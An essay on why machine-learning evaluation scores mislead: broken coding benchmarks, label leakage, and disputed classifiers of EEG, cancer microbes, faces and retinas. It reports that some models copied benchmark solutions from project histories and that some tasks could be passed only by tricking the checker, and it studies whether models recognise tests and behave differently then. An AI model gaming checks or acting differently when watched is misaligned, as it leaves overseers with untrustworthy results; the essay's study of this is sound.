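OpenAI's first audit recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice after finding that about 30% of its tasks are also broken. An automated review with a final human check marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken. In 4.1% of all tasks, the main fault was weak tests, which make a task easier. The remaining 23.3% had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, the highest possible honest score would be 76.7%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either some models guessed or remembered the missing details,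 or the reviewers judged some tasks too harshly, or the models found the answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of 100 of the benchmark's tasks, found one task that resembles the deliberate contradictions in ImpossibleBench. An operator called "is not one of" should return true when a value is missing from a list, but the tests came from a faulty version of the software and require false, so a model that follows the description must fail.

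The opposite mistake is to treat a score of zero as proof that a task is hard. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks, from another coding benchmark, that no model had passed without cheating. They used runs of the task author's solution, which should pass, and of an empty solution, which should fail. For 14 tasks, the author's solution failed. Technical breakdowns explained most of the failures on another 8, and 4 could be passed only by tricking the checker. For 21, the evidence was too thin to tell. That left 78 tasks that had a working solution and that the models had failed. For 53 of those, the author's solution had run only once.

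## Label leakage: data that give the answer away

In label leakage, the test data themselves contain hints to the answers because of how people put the data together. This differs from a coding model copying a solution it found in a project's history.

An influential early paper on leakage, by Kaufman and colleagues (2012), covers inputs that stand in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan build on it in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) and define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. The relationship doesn't hold in the population that the claim describes, so the measured score is usually higher than the classifier would get on that population.

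Leakage differs from overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training cases. Testing on fresh cases from the same source reveals overfitting because those patterns don't recur, but it can miss leakage. In the yes/no example, every new form would name the clinic and so give the same hint.

Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" both for contamination, which helps a model only with test questions that were in its training data, and for leaky data sets, which help it with cases it has never seen.

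Leakage is hardest to distinguish from a correlation that is real but unwanted. A catheter on a chest X-ray is part of hospital care, and a model that relies on it will keep its score wherever doctors use catheters in the same way. Whether a correlation counts as leakage depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. That input doesn't exist yet for a new, undiagnosed patient, but it would be legitimate, and the task easy, for an insurer looking for existing cases in pharmacy records.

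### Types of leakage and how common they are

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test cases mix | No test set | Researchers score a model on its own training cases |
| | Joint preprocessing | Researchers copy rare cases to balance the data and only then split them, so copies of one case land on both sides |
| | Joint selection of inputs | Researchers pick the measurements that best match the labels of all cases, then split them |
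| | Duplicates | The same case occurs in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Inputs that stand in for the label | Blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure |
| Test cases differ from the population in the claim | Temporal leakage | The model trains on data from after the events it has to predict |
| | Dependent cases | Tissue images from one patient occur in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
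| | Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

The last type, leaving out borderline cases, is leakage only in a broad sense. It gives the system no information about any label, but it makes the test population easier to classify than the one in the claim. It therefore violates the first premise of the argument against impossible scores (that the score comes from the stated population), not the second (that the system had no other information).

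The 2023 paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. In May 2024 the project's web page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, put the total at 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of these. Twenty of the 41 reviews behind the total state how many papers they examined, and together they found faults in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. The share ranged from 15% to 100% across reviews. The 55% is not an estimate for science as a whole, because people may be more likely to review a field when they already suspect trouble there. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some errors.

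Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed research on predicting civil wars from facts such as a country's income, poverty rate and form of government. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate cases and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed that complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

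Three of the four teams made mistakes in imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates. One team imputed the training and test cases together, and two others misused a data set that had already been imputed. The fourth team used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. With the errors corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three cases, and in the other their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of the simple models too, but complex models fit spurious patterns more easily and so gained more.

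None of the corrected models did better than an even simpler rule, which predicts war wherever there was war the year before and peace everywhere else, according to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science blog post about an early version of the study.

### Time: images decoded from brain recordings

Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Six people each viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 of each kind, for half a second per photograph. All 50 photographs of one kind appeared in a single 25-second block, with ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. The researchers used 80% of the photographs for training and 10% for testing, so a test recording usually came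 within seconds of training recordings with the same label.

EEG signals drift slowly for reasons unrelated to what a person sees. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2020) describes the signal as containing a clock. In the block design, the time of a recording is enough to determine the kind of object shown. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 82.9% among 40 equally likely kinds requires at least 3.8 bits of information per recording. A clock accurate enough to identify the block supplies 5.3 bits, which is enough to identify the kind every time.

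In an earlier study, the same group at Purdue University repeated the experiment with the pictures in random order. Six attempts with nine classifiers all gave chance accuracy. The group also recorded the block design in two sessions, training on one and testing on the other. Accuracy was still inflated when both sessions showed the kinds of picture in the same order, but fell to chance when the order differed.

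Ahmed and colleagues then tried random order with 20 times as much data. One man viewed 40,000 pictures, 1,000 of each kind, in ten sessions totalling more than 60 hours. Two of five classifiers beat chance, with accuracies of 5.0% and 5.1%, and the type of network behind the 82.9% figure scored 2.2%. An accuracy of 5.1% requires only about 0.016 bits per recording. EEG may carry much more, since a trained classifier's accuracy gives only a minimum for the information in the recordings. Ahmed and colleagues also analysed only the first half-second of each two-second viewing and did not remove the traces of eye blinks and muscle movements.

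The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They concede that slow drift inflated the 83%. After filtering the signal, they still reached about 50% on the same data, which they regard as the real result. They also ran their classifiers on recordings from the blank screens between blocks. If the classifiers were relying on when a recording was made, they argue, they should assign a blank screen to the kind of image shown just before or just after it. The classifiers did so only slightly more often than chance.

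Palazzo and colleagues also dispute the Purdue group's most direct evidence that classifiers were picking up the time of recording. The Purdue group had replaced the true labels on random-order recordings with false ones that marked only the stretch of the session each recording came from. Classifiers could predict the false labels about half the time. When Palazzo and colleagues tried this with their own recordings, the false labels raised accuracy by less than 10%. They attribute the difference to the length of the Purdue sessions, which lasted more than 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about 4 minutes in the original experiment. In their view, bored participants stop responding to the pictures, so the signal contains little but drift.

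The 50% remains poorly supported despite this defence. Those test pictures still came from the same 25-second blocks as the training pictures, and filtering may not remove every similarity between neighbouring seconds of EEG. The blank-screen test is also weaker than it looks, since a classifier trained on responses to pictures could fail on a blank screen simply because the signal changes when the pictures stop. Most importantly, when Palazzo and colleagues showed pictures in random order and used the correct labels, their own accuracy was at chance.

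Defenders of block designs can answer that blocks produce stronger brain responses than random order does, which is a standard reason for using them. That would explain a lower score, but the Purdue test with two block-design sessions in different orders also came out at chance. Boredom is a less likely explanation for the low score in the 40,000-picture study, because Ahmed and colleagues checked that the brain's usual response to a new picture appeared in all 100 runs. Palazzo and colleagues say that both sides' experiments were small and that the question needs more work.

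### Preprocessing: microbes and cancer types

In 2020, Poore, Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that each type of cancer has its own mixture of microbes. They searched 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large US collection, for microbial DNA, and built models that told each cancer type from all the others. Most of the models were 95–100% accurate, and some worked from blood samples, which suggested a new kind of cancer test.

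Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, traced much of this accuracy to normalization, a step that adjusts the counts to remove differences between laboratories. For example, the virus *Hepandensovirus* had a raw count of zero in all 79 tumour samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. After normalization, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the whole collection had a value that low. A rule based on this one number would find 90% of the adrenal tumours with a false positive rate of about 0.4%, using a virus that was not detected in any of them.

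Gihawi and colleagues then took the normalized values for microbes and samples whose raw counts were all zero. Classifiers trained on these values had a median true positive rate of 94% and a median specificity of 90% across 32 cancer types. For 14 types, they did at least as well as the published models. Gihawi and colleagues conclude that normalization had added information about the cancer type to the data.

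Under the data processing inequality, processing cannot add information about the label beyond what is in its whole input. A column of zeros has no such information, but normalization also uses other columns, so the normalized column can have some. *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* (Austin and Korem, 2025) makes this point with a common transformation, the centred log-ratio. This transformation adds a small number to every count, because zero has no logarithm, then divides each count by the sample's geometric mean and takes the logarithm.

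Suppose one tumour has counts of 0, 99 and 99 for three microbes, and another has 0, 9 and 9. If the transformation adds 1 to each count and uses logarithms to base 10, the zero becomes −1.33 in the first tumour and −0.67 in the second. The two values differ because the other counts differ, and the transformation does not use the labels. The transformed sample as a whole carries no more information than the raw sample, but one of its columns carries more than it did before. Austin and Korem found the same effect in real data, where a bacterium that occurred in only one of 40 women's vaginal samples was statistically associated with premature birth after the transformation.

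The all-zero test was not a valid negative control, because the normalized values could legitimately reflect the rest of each sample. Austin and Korem applied the centred log-ratio to the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had singled out, and for three of them it produced values linked to the cancer type. They add that this doesn't validate the original study. Both had also signed the original team's reply to its critics.

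Their explanation doesn't fit the repeated values well. Under the centred log-ratio, each value depends on the sample's own counts, so 71 different tumours would be very unlikely to agree to nine decimal places. Similarly, in the head and neck data, 61 of 70 normal samples shared just three values for a virus that had a count of zero in all of them. Values shared by whole groups suggest a step that treats groups of samples alike, such as a correction for the centre that sequenced them. If one centre handled most samples of a certain cancer, this correction could give that cancer distinctive values without using the cancer labels. This is a conjecture, but it is compatible with the original team's description of its method.

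In their reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) state that the normalization had no access to the cancer type. They also trained separate models on raw and normalized counts within each of seven sequencing centres. The two sets of models had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar microbes. This is good evidence that the raw counts differ between cancer types within a centre. It doesn't show that the published scores were sound, because a mark that identifies the centre could help a model that compares samples from all the centres, even though it is useless within one.

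The raw counts also included human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Poore and colleagues had removed DNA that matched the human genome, but more than a million human fragments remained in a typical sample. They compared what was left with a microbial database that did not include the human genome, and some of its draft bacterial genomes contained human DNA. They reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments in bladder cancer samples, where Gihawi and colleagues found 36. Human DNA differs between tumours and between laboratories, so models could have used it to recognise cancer types, but that signal would not be microbial.

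Sepich-Poore and colleagues answer that only about 1% of the genomes in their databases contained human sequences, and that the critics had used a more complete human genome published after the original study. They repeated the analysis with cleaned databases and with the critics' method, and report that the cancer types still differed.

According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), *Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors, and other papers had cited it 610 times by then. Rijvers's chronology of the dispute, *Cancer microbiome drama*, says the journal retracted it because the errors affected some findings and the data no longer supported the conclusions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Knight called the retraction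 warranted but maintained that the main conclusions are true.

At least one later study that used the same data was also withdrawn. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted their paper on predicting patients' survival and response to drugs because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method.

Scientists still disagree about whether a smaller signal exists. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* describes a later study by some of the critics, who examined 5,734 samples and found no link for many types of cancer. On the other side, *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* compared the two camps' microbial profiles. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, one camp's profile was closer to the other camp's profile of the same cancer than to its profiles of other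 cancers. The study presents this as proof that the signatures are biological. However, both camps used tissue from the same collection, so microbes that got into the samples in the laboratory could also explain the agreement. The review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* calls the question unresolved for samples with very little microbial DNA.

### Sampling: was this text in the training data?

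A membership inference attack is a method for finding out whether a model's training data included a particular text. People use these attacks to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions. To measure how well an attack works, researchers need texts the model trained on (members) and texts it did not train on (non-members). Developers of large language models rarely publish their training data, so researchers often guess, treating old web pages as members and pages written after the model's training as non-members.

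In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested rules that never consult a model on eight such data sets. Without label leakage, these blind rules should score at chance, but they beat the best published attack on all eight. The table shows six of the data sets. Where it lists a false positive rate, the scores are true positive rates at that rate.

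| Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from after the start of 2023 | 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Preprints from before March 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
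| Preprints from February 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| English image captions | Captions translated into English by a program | 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Old books added to Project Gutenberg, an online library, before February 2019 | Old books added later | 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The rules are simple. For the Wikipedia pages, labeling a text a member if it mentions no date from 2023 or later was enough to identify 52.3% of the members. The 94.7% came from a classifier that uses only which words occur in a text. For the first set of preprints, the rule labels a paper a member if it cites nothing from 2022 or later.

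The makers of some of these data sets had tried to prevent label leakage. Both groups of old books, for example, first appeared in print between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the ending of a web link in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", so the link could reveal which group a book belonged to. The captions could be told apart because translation software never produces certain characters that people's web pages contain. Even for preprints one month apart, those from March were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month.

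These results don't prove that the published attacks rely on dates, because an attack that uses the model may get some information from it. But the Wikipedia test can't show that it does. A rule that never uses the model is right about 95% of the time on an even mix of these pages. An attack's score would be evidence of anything in the model only if it were higher than that, and none of the attacks came close.

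Das and colleagues recommend testing membership inference attacks on models whose developers drew the training data at random from a larger pool and published the rest. A random draw makes membership independent of date, topic and formatting, so a rule that never looks at the model should score at chance. If the developers also filtered the training data, the evaluator has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

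More recent research tries to detect whether a model was trained on a whole data set, instead of a single text. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that attacks on single items do hardly better than guessing as training sets grow. They studied models that make predictions from tables. No single signal revealed much about whether a model had trained on a given table, but a combination of many signals reached an AUROC of up to 0.99, depending on the model. An evaluator should still check how well a blind rule could separate the same tables, since the tables developers choose for training may differ in kind from those they leave out.

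### Format: prompts that look like tests

Some AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, which would make safety tests unreliable. To find out whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. They usually train it on benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use. But benchmark questions also look different from chat messages. For example, many are multiple-choice.

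Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a two-by-two design that separated the two properties. The first two groups of prompts were benchmark questions and real users' messages, matched for length. The third was users' messages that a second AI model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The fourth was opening lines from a collection of dialogues that researchers use as a test. The table shows the share of each group that two probes classified as a test.

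| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Dialogue lines from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe followed the layout almost perfectly. It almost never classified users' messages as tests when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout, so style was not the cause. Some of the rewritten messages also contained a leak, an answer that the rewriting model had filled in. When Devbunova removed these answers, the share classified as tests rose from 55–70% to about 94%.

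The standard probe's score of 98.8% was correct for the prompts it was built on, where tests and benchmark layout occur together. That score does not show that the model recognises tests, because the probe would have scored the same if the model recognised only the layout.

Devbunova takes the second probe's success as a sign that a probe can learn the difference between testing and ordinary use when layout no longer predicts the answer, but the evidence for this is thin. The probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same sources, so it may have learned to recognise the dialogue collection, whose lines are also shorter than the other prompts. When Devbunova gave it 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, all certainly tests, it classified none of them as tests. The study covers one fairly small model and only the simplest kind of probe, and Devbunova doesn't claim that models are unable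 to recognise tests.

### How to expose leakage

An evaluator can start with a baseline that is given everything except the supposed signal. For a brain decoder, this might be the time of each recording; for a cancer test, the centre that processed the sample; and for a detector of training data, the date of the text. If a simple classifier matches the claimed score using only this information, the score is not evidence for the claim, though the system may still have used the real signal. In the block-design experiment, a table of recording times would have been right 100% of the time, without any brain recordings or a neural network.

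The next step is to check how the researchers divided the data. Suppose a study has 100 patients with ten tissue images each, and the researchers randomly assign 80% of the images to training. A test image will then almost always have another image from the same patient in the training set (the chance that it has none is about one in two million), so a classifier can score well by recognising patients. If the claim is about new patients, all ten images of a patient have to go into either the training set or the test set. Similarly, a forecasting model has to be trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, and a brain decoder has to be tested on blocks it did not train on, in a different order.

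Randomly dividing the data prevents leakage in membership inference but causes it in the tissue image example. In membership inference, the division decides the label, and a label decided at random can't be linked to dates or formatting. Showing pictures in random order protects a brain experiment for the same reason. The tissue images already have labels, and the division decides which cases are new to the system.

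Data from a new site are a stronger test, because many leaks are local. Kapoor and Narayanan mention pneumonia-detection models that did not generalize from one hospital to another because the hospitals produced images in subtly different ways. A lower score at a new site doesn't prove leakage, since the patients may also differ. A similar score is reassuring only if the new site doesn't share the leak. For example, a second laboratory that shows pictures in the same blocks and the same order would reproduce the first one's result even if that result came from the leak.

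Kapoor and Narayanan have also written a 21-question form in which researchers must argue that their test cases are separate, their inputs legitimate and their test population the right one. They found that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. Others can check the answers only if the researchers share their code and data, and Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found any of those four errors by reading the papers alone.

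## Classifiers said to read faces, retinas and chest X-rays

To show that a classifier's score is impossible, an evaluator needs a limit on how accurate any classifier could be from the same input, and nobody has a good one for pictures of people. Nobody knows how faces are distributed among people with a criminal record, or retinas among autistic children. Classifiers that recognise race from X-rays and sex from retinas show that a picture can carry a strong signal that experts can't see, so an evaluator can't reject a claim about faces just because it is surprising. In the disputes below, critics made most of their progress by asking where the pictures came from.

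### Criminality from identity photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, reprint an experiment on Chinese men's faces and answer its critics. They collected identity photographs of 1,856 men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars, and labelled 730 of them criminals and 1,126 non-criminals. The best of their four classifiers, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.954. A classifier that labelled every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

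A program had gathered the non-criminals' photographs from the internet, and most were portraits that organisations such as law firms and estate agencies had taken for their websites. The criminals' photographs were government identity portraits, 330 from wanted notices and 400 from one city's police. People usually try to look approachable in a photograph for an employer's website and have less reason to in one for an identity card. About half of the non-criminals also had university degrees. A classifier could use any such difference to tell the two groups apart.

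Wu and Zhang report that the criminals had, on average, a more curved upper lip, slightly closer eyes, and a smaller angle between the lines from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth. Smiling widens the mouth and so enlarges that angle, and critics suggested that the classifier was separating smiling men from unsmiling ones. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the typical non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look. But a relaxed look would be enough for a classifier, and it may come from the occasion of the photograph. The published averages also show that these three features don't explain the classifier's AUROC of 0.954, which requires a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations. The mouth angle separates the groups by about 0.7.

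When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only real differences between the groups could explain the original score. But this test can't show whether those differences lie in the men or in the photographs. Wu and Zhang also added visible noise to the pictures to mask traces of particular cameras, and the network's accuracy fell to 76.9%. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the eye corners lost less accuracy, ending between 77% and 79%. This is fair evidence that camera noise wasn't the whole explanation, but expression and distance to the camera also change the positions of those points.

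They could have run a better control on their own data by training a classifier to separate the criminals in the wanted notices from those in the police files. Always naming the larger group would be right 55% of the time. A score far above that would suggest that the network recognised the source of the photos, although the two groups may also have committed different kinds of crime, which could explain the score too.

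Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, tested a later claim by Hashemi and Hall, who had reported 97% accuracy in telling police mugshots from faces in five research collections. The mugshots were printed photographs digitised with the same model of camera, while the other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras and used a different file format. Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the directions of edges in 1,721 mugshots from the same police collection and 1,721 faces from a standard research collection. It was right 95.9% of the time on pictures it had not seen. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminals.

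One of the researchers behind the 97% figure told Bowyer and colleagues that the team had agreed with the journal to retract the paper. A McGill University article reports that a George Mason University paper on criminality in faces, apparently the same one, was withdrawn because the researchers had not sought ethics approval. If it is the same paper, the stated reason for the retraction did not concern the photographs.

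Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study that predicts labels for images if the pictures for different labels come entirely from different sources. This rule would have stopped both criminality papers, and a reviewer can apply it in minutes. But it doesn't cover sources that partly overlap. If 90% of the criminals' pictures come from one source and 90% of the others' from another, a classifier that only recognises sources will score 90%, and the paper will still pass.

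Bowyer and colleagues also argue that any program that claims to detect criminality from a face must fail in principle. They imagine photographs of one person before they think of a crime, while they plan it, after they commit it, in prison and after release, and ask which should be labelled "criminal". Neither planning a crime nor being convicted changes a face, so nearly identical inputs can have different labels, which puts the limit on accuracy below 100%. The limit is still above chance. Bowyer and colleagues accept that programs can estimate age and sex from a face, and courts convict young men far more often than old women, so a classifier that used only age and sex would do better than a coin toss on an even mix of convicted and other adults.

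One of their suggestions for a more convincing experiment, using pairs of identical twins in which one twin has a criminal record, comes close to measuring the limit. If researchers instead drew twin pairs at random and found that only one twin had a record in 20% of them, the formula for repeated inputs would give a Bayes error of at least 11% for any classifier that relies only on facial structure the twins share.

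In their reply, Wu and Zhang call it a "serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth. The 330 men from the wanted notices were only suspects. Wu and Zhang also concede that they could not control for social class and expect that their score would drop if they did. They oppose any practical use of the classifier, partly because of the base rate. Assuming that 0.36% of men are offenders, they calculate that a man the classifier flags has only a 4.39% chance of being one. In a population of 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 of the 360 offenders and about 7,000 other men. The calculation assumes a true positive rate of 89%, which is close to the network's accuracy, but a somewhat lower rate would change the result little.

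Nobody could have stated a useful limit for this task beforehand. The evaluator's second premise was false. It held that the system had information about the labels only through the stated input, here the man's face.

### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In 2017 Wang and Kosinski reported that a computer could tell gay from straight people by their faces better than human judges could. *Author Note*, by Kosinski and Wang, summarises the study and answers objections to it. Wang and Kosinski ran more than 35,000 photographs of white Americans from a dating website through existing face-recognition software, which turns each face into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier to predict sexual orientation from those numbers. The AUROC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five.

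The study caused an outcry. According to Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017), the journal that had accepted it reviewed it again, including its ethics. The paper appeared in 2018.

Wang and Kosinski found that gay men's faces were slightly more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine than straight women's. They saw this as consistent with the theory that hormones before birth influence both the face and sexual orientation. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked for a simpler explanation by asking 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians, gay people wore glasses more often than straight people, and straight men under 31 were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache than other men of that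 age.

They then measured how often such answers correctly identify the lesbian in a pair of women. Guesses based on eyeshadow alone were right 63% of the time, and guesses based on seven questions, mostly about make-up and hair, were right 70% of the time. This almost matches the network's AUROC of 0.71 for women, which measures the same thing. Guesses based on height, a physical difference between the groups, were right only 51% of the time.

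The survey shows that grooming carries enough information to produce the network's score for women, but it can't show that the network used grooming. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no equivalent figure for men, for whom the network did better.

Their argument about camera angle is supported by less evidence. They suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and that straight women tend to do so from above. They infer this from features of the averaged faces, such as how dark the nostrils look, and did not measure the angle of any individual photograph.

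Kosinski and Wang answer that the face-recognition software was built to recognise the same person in different pictures, so it should ignore anything that changes between them. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite experiments by Tom White, who trained classifiers on the software's output. One told happy expressions from neutral ones 92% of the time, and another picked out faces turned to the right with no errors in 576 images. The output therefore contains some information about expression and pose.

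The other replies are stronger. The classifier scored about as well on photographs from Facebook, and the outline of the face alone gave over 70% for men and over 60% for women. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that people also choose their own Facebook pictures. In an earlier study they cite, people identified gay men correctly about 58% of the time from pictures on social media, but only 52% from pictures the men's friends had posted.

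*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) repeated the work on predicting sexual orientation from faces, using 20,910 photographs from dating websites that were not limited to one race or country. Its neural network was 68% accurate for men and 77% for women, whereas the original study had found men easier to classify. Leuner then blurred the photographs until little remained except the main colours of the face and its immediate background. A classifier given only these blurred images was still 63% accurate for men and 72% for women, which is most of the network's advantage over guessing. Another classifier, given only the positions of facial features and the outline of the face, did about as well, with 62% and 72%. The results therefore don't show whether shape or presentation matters more.

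Leuner's study found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation, which counts against the argument from camera angle. The models' predictions also stayed the same across portraits in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had changed their make-up, glasses and pose, though these were only a handful of pictures of a few people.

Kosinski and Wang list a second replication by an independent team, Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), whose title attributes the effect to self-presentation. They rightly add that a threat to privacy remains even if the whole signal comes from grooming, since people make many such choices without thinking. The claim that dating photographs reveal something about orientation has held up on new data, but there has been no fair test of whether fixed facial structure reveals it. Such a test would need researchers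 to photograph everyone under the same conditions.

Wang and Kosinski randomly removed some users so that the gay and straight groups would match in size and age. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* quotes critics who argue that this procedure left the researchers some discretion, and who repeated it on 5 million reshuffled versions of the data.

### How many people a classifier would wrongly flag

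Wang and Kosinski's AUROCs don't depend on how common each group is, but the number of false alarms does. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) criticises studies of this kind for stripping the social context from what they measure. In Leuner's summary of the paper's argument, a classifier would have to be very accurate to be useful in the general population because gay people are a minority.

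Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 people are gay, the share Kosinski and Wang use, and that the classifier's scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows the results of two policies. The first flags the 100 people with the highest scores. The second sets the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores, where the false positive rate equals the share of gay people the classifier misses.

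| Classifier | AUROC | Top 100: rightly flagged | Top 100: wrongly flagged | Halfway threshold: rightly flagged | Halfway threshold: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, one photograph | 0.71 | 20 | 80 | 46 | 323 |
| Men, one photograph | 0.81 | 30 | 70 | 51 | 249 |
| Men, five photographs | 0.91 | 44 | 56 | 58 | 160 |

With one photograph per man and the halfway threshold, 83% of the men the classifier flags are straight. With five photographs per man, Kosinski and Wang found 47 gay men among the top 100, close to the 44 in the table. They point out that even a perfect classifier would have 30 false alarms in its top 100, because there are only 70 gay men to find. Of the 10 men with the highest scores, 9 were gay. A government that wanted to persecute gay men could therefore use the scores to choose whom to investigate, and would harm many straight men as well.

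The classifier's 0.91 is an AUROC, not an accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the 93% accuracy of calling everyone straight. Some critics made that comparison, and Kosinski and Wang accept it, replying that accuracy is a poor measure. With the most accurate threshold, the bell-curve model gives an accuracy of about 94.4%, but the classifier would find only about 24 of the 70 gay men.

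The 0.91 score on dating photographs doesn't require any premise of the evaluator's argument to be false, because nobody has established a limit below 0.91. The second premise becomes doubtful only if the stated input is facial structure. The first premise fails if someone applies the score to passport photographs or to people who hide their sexual orientation, since those populations differ from the users of a dating site.

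### Autism from retinal photographs

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, trained neural networks to distinguish autistic children and teenagers from non-autistic ones using photographs of the retina. The two groups were matched for age and sex, and each had 479 participants and 945 photographs. On participants not used in training, the AUROC, true positive rate, specificity and accuracy were all 1.00.

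All the participants were patients of one hospital in Seoul. The researchers recruited the autistic participants through the department of child psychiatry between April and October 2022, but for the comparison group they searched the eye department's files for photographs from December 2007 to February 2023.

A classifier given only the date of each photograph would do very well on these data. If the comparison photographs were spread evenly over those 183 months, only about 4% would fall within the seven months of autism recruitment. Labelling every participant from those months autistic, and everyone else not autistic, would then be correct about 98% of the time. The networks did not receive the dates, but cameras, settings and software change over 15 years, and images can contain traces of these changes.

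One such trace was visible in most of the comparison images, which had panels showing the patient's age and sex and the date of the examination. Kim and colleagues removed the panels by cropping the top and bottom 10% of the images. But the panels suggest that the two sets of images had gone through different equipment or software, and cropping would not remove differences in colour, sharpness or compression.

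The patients may also have differed in ways unrelated to autism. Children who visit an eye department are probably more likely than others to be short-sighted, and short sight can change how the optic disc looks. Kim and colleagues excluded eye diseases that may affect the retina, but don't list short sight among their examples of these diseases.

Kim and colleagues had a biological explanation for the score. Earlier studies had found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in autistic people's retinas, and the networks' heat maps highlighted the optic disc. When the researchers blacked out the parts of each image that the heat map ranked as least important, the AUROC stayed at 1.00 with only 10% of the image left. But a difference in colour or sharpness would appear throughout a photograph, so a small piece would also be enough to detect it. They could have tested this by blacking out the optic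 disc and keeping the rest. If the AUROC had stayed at 1.00, the disc could not have been the whole explanation.

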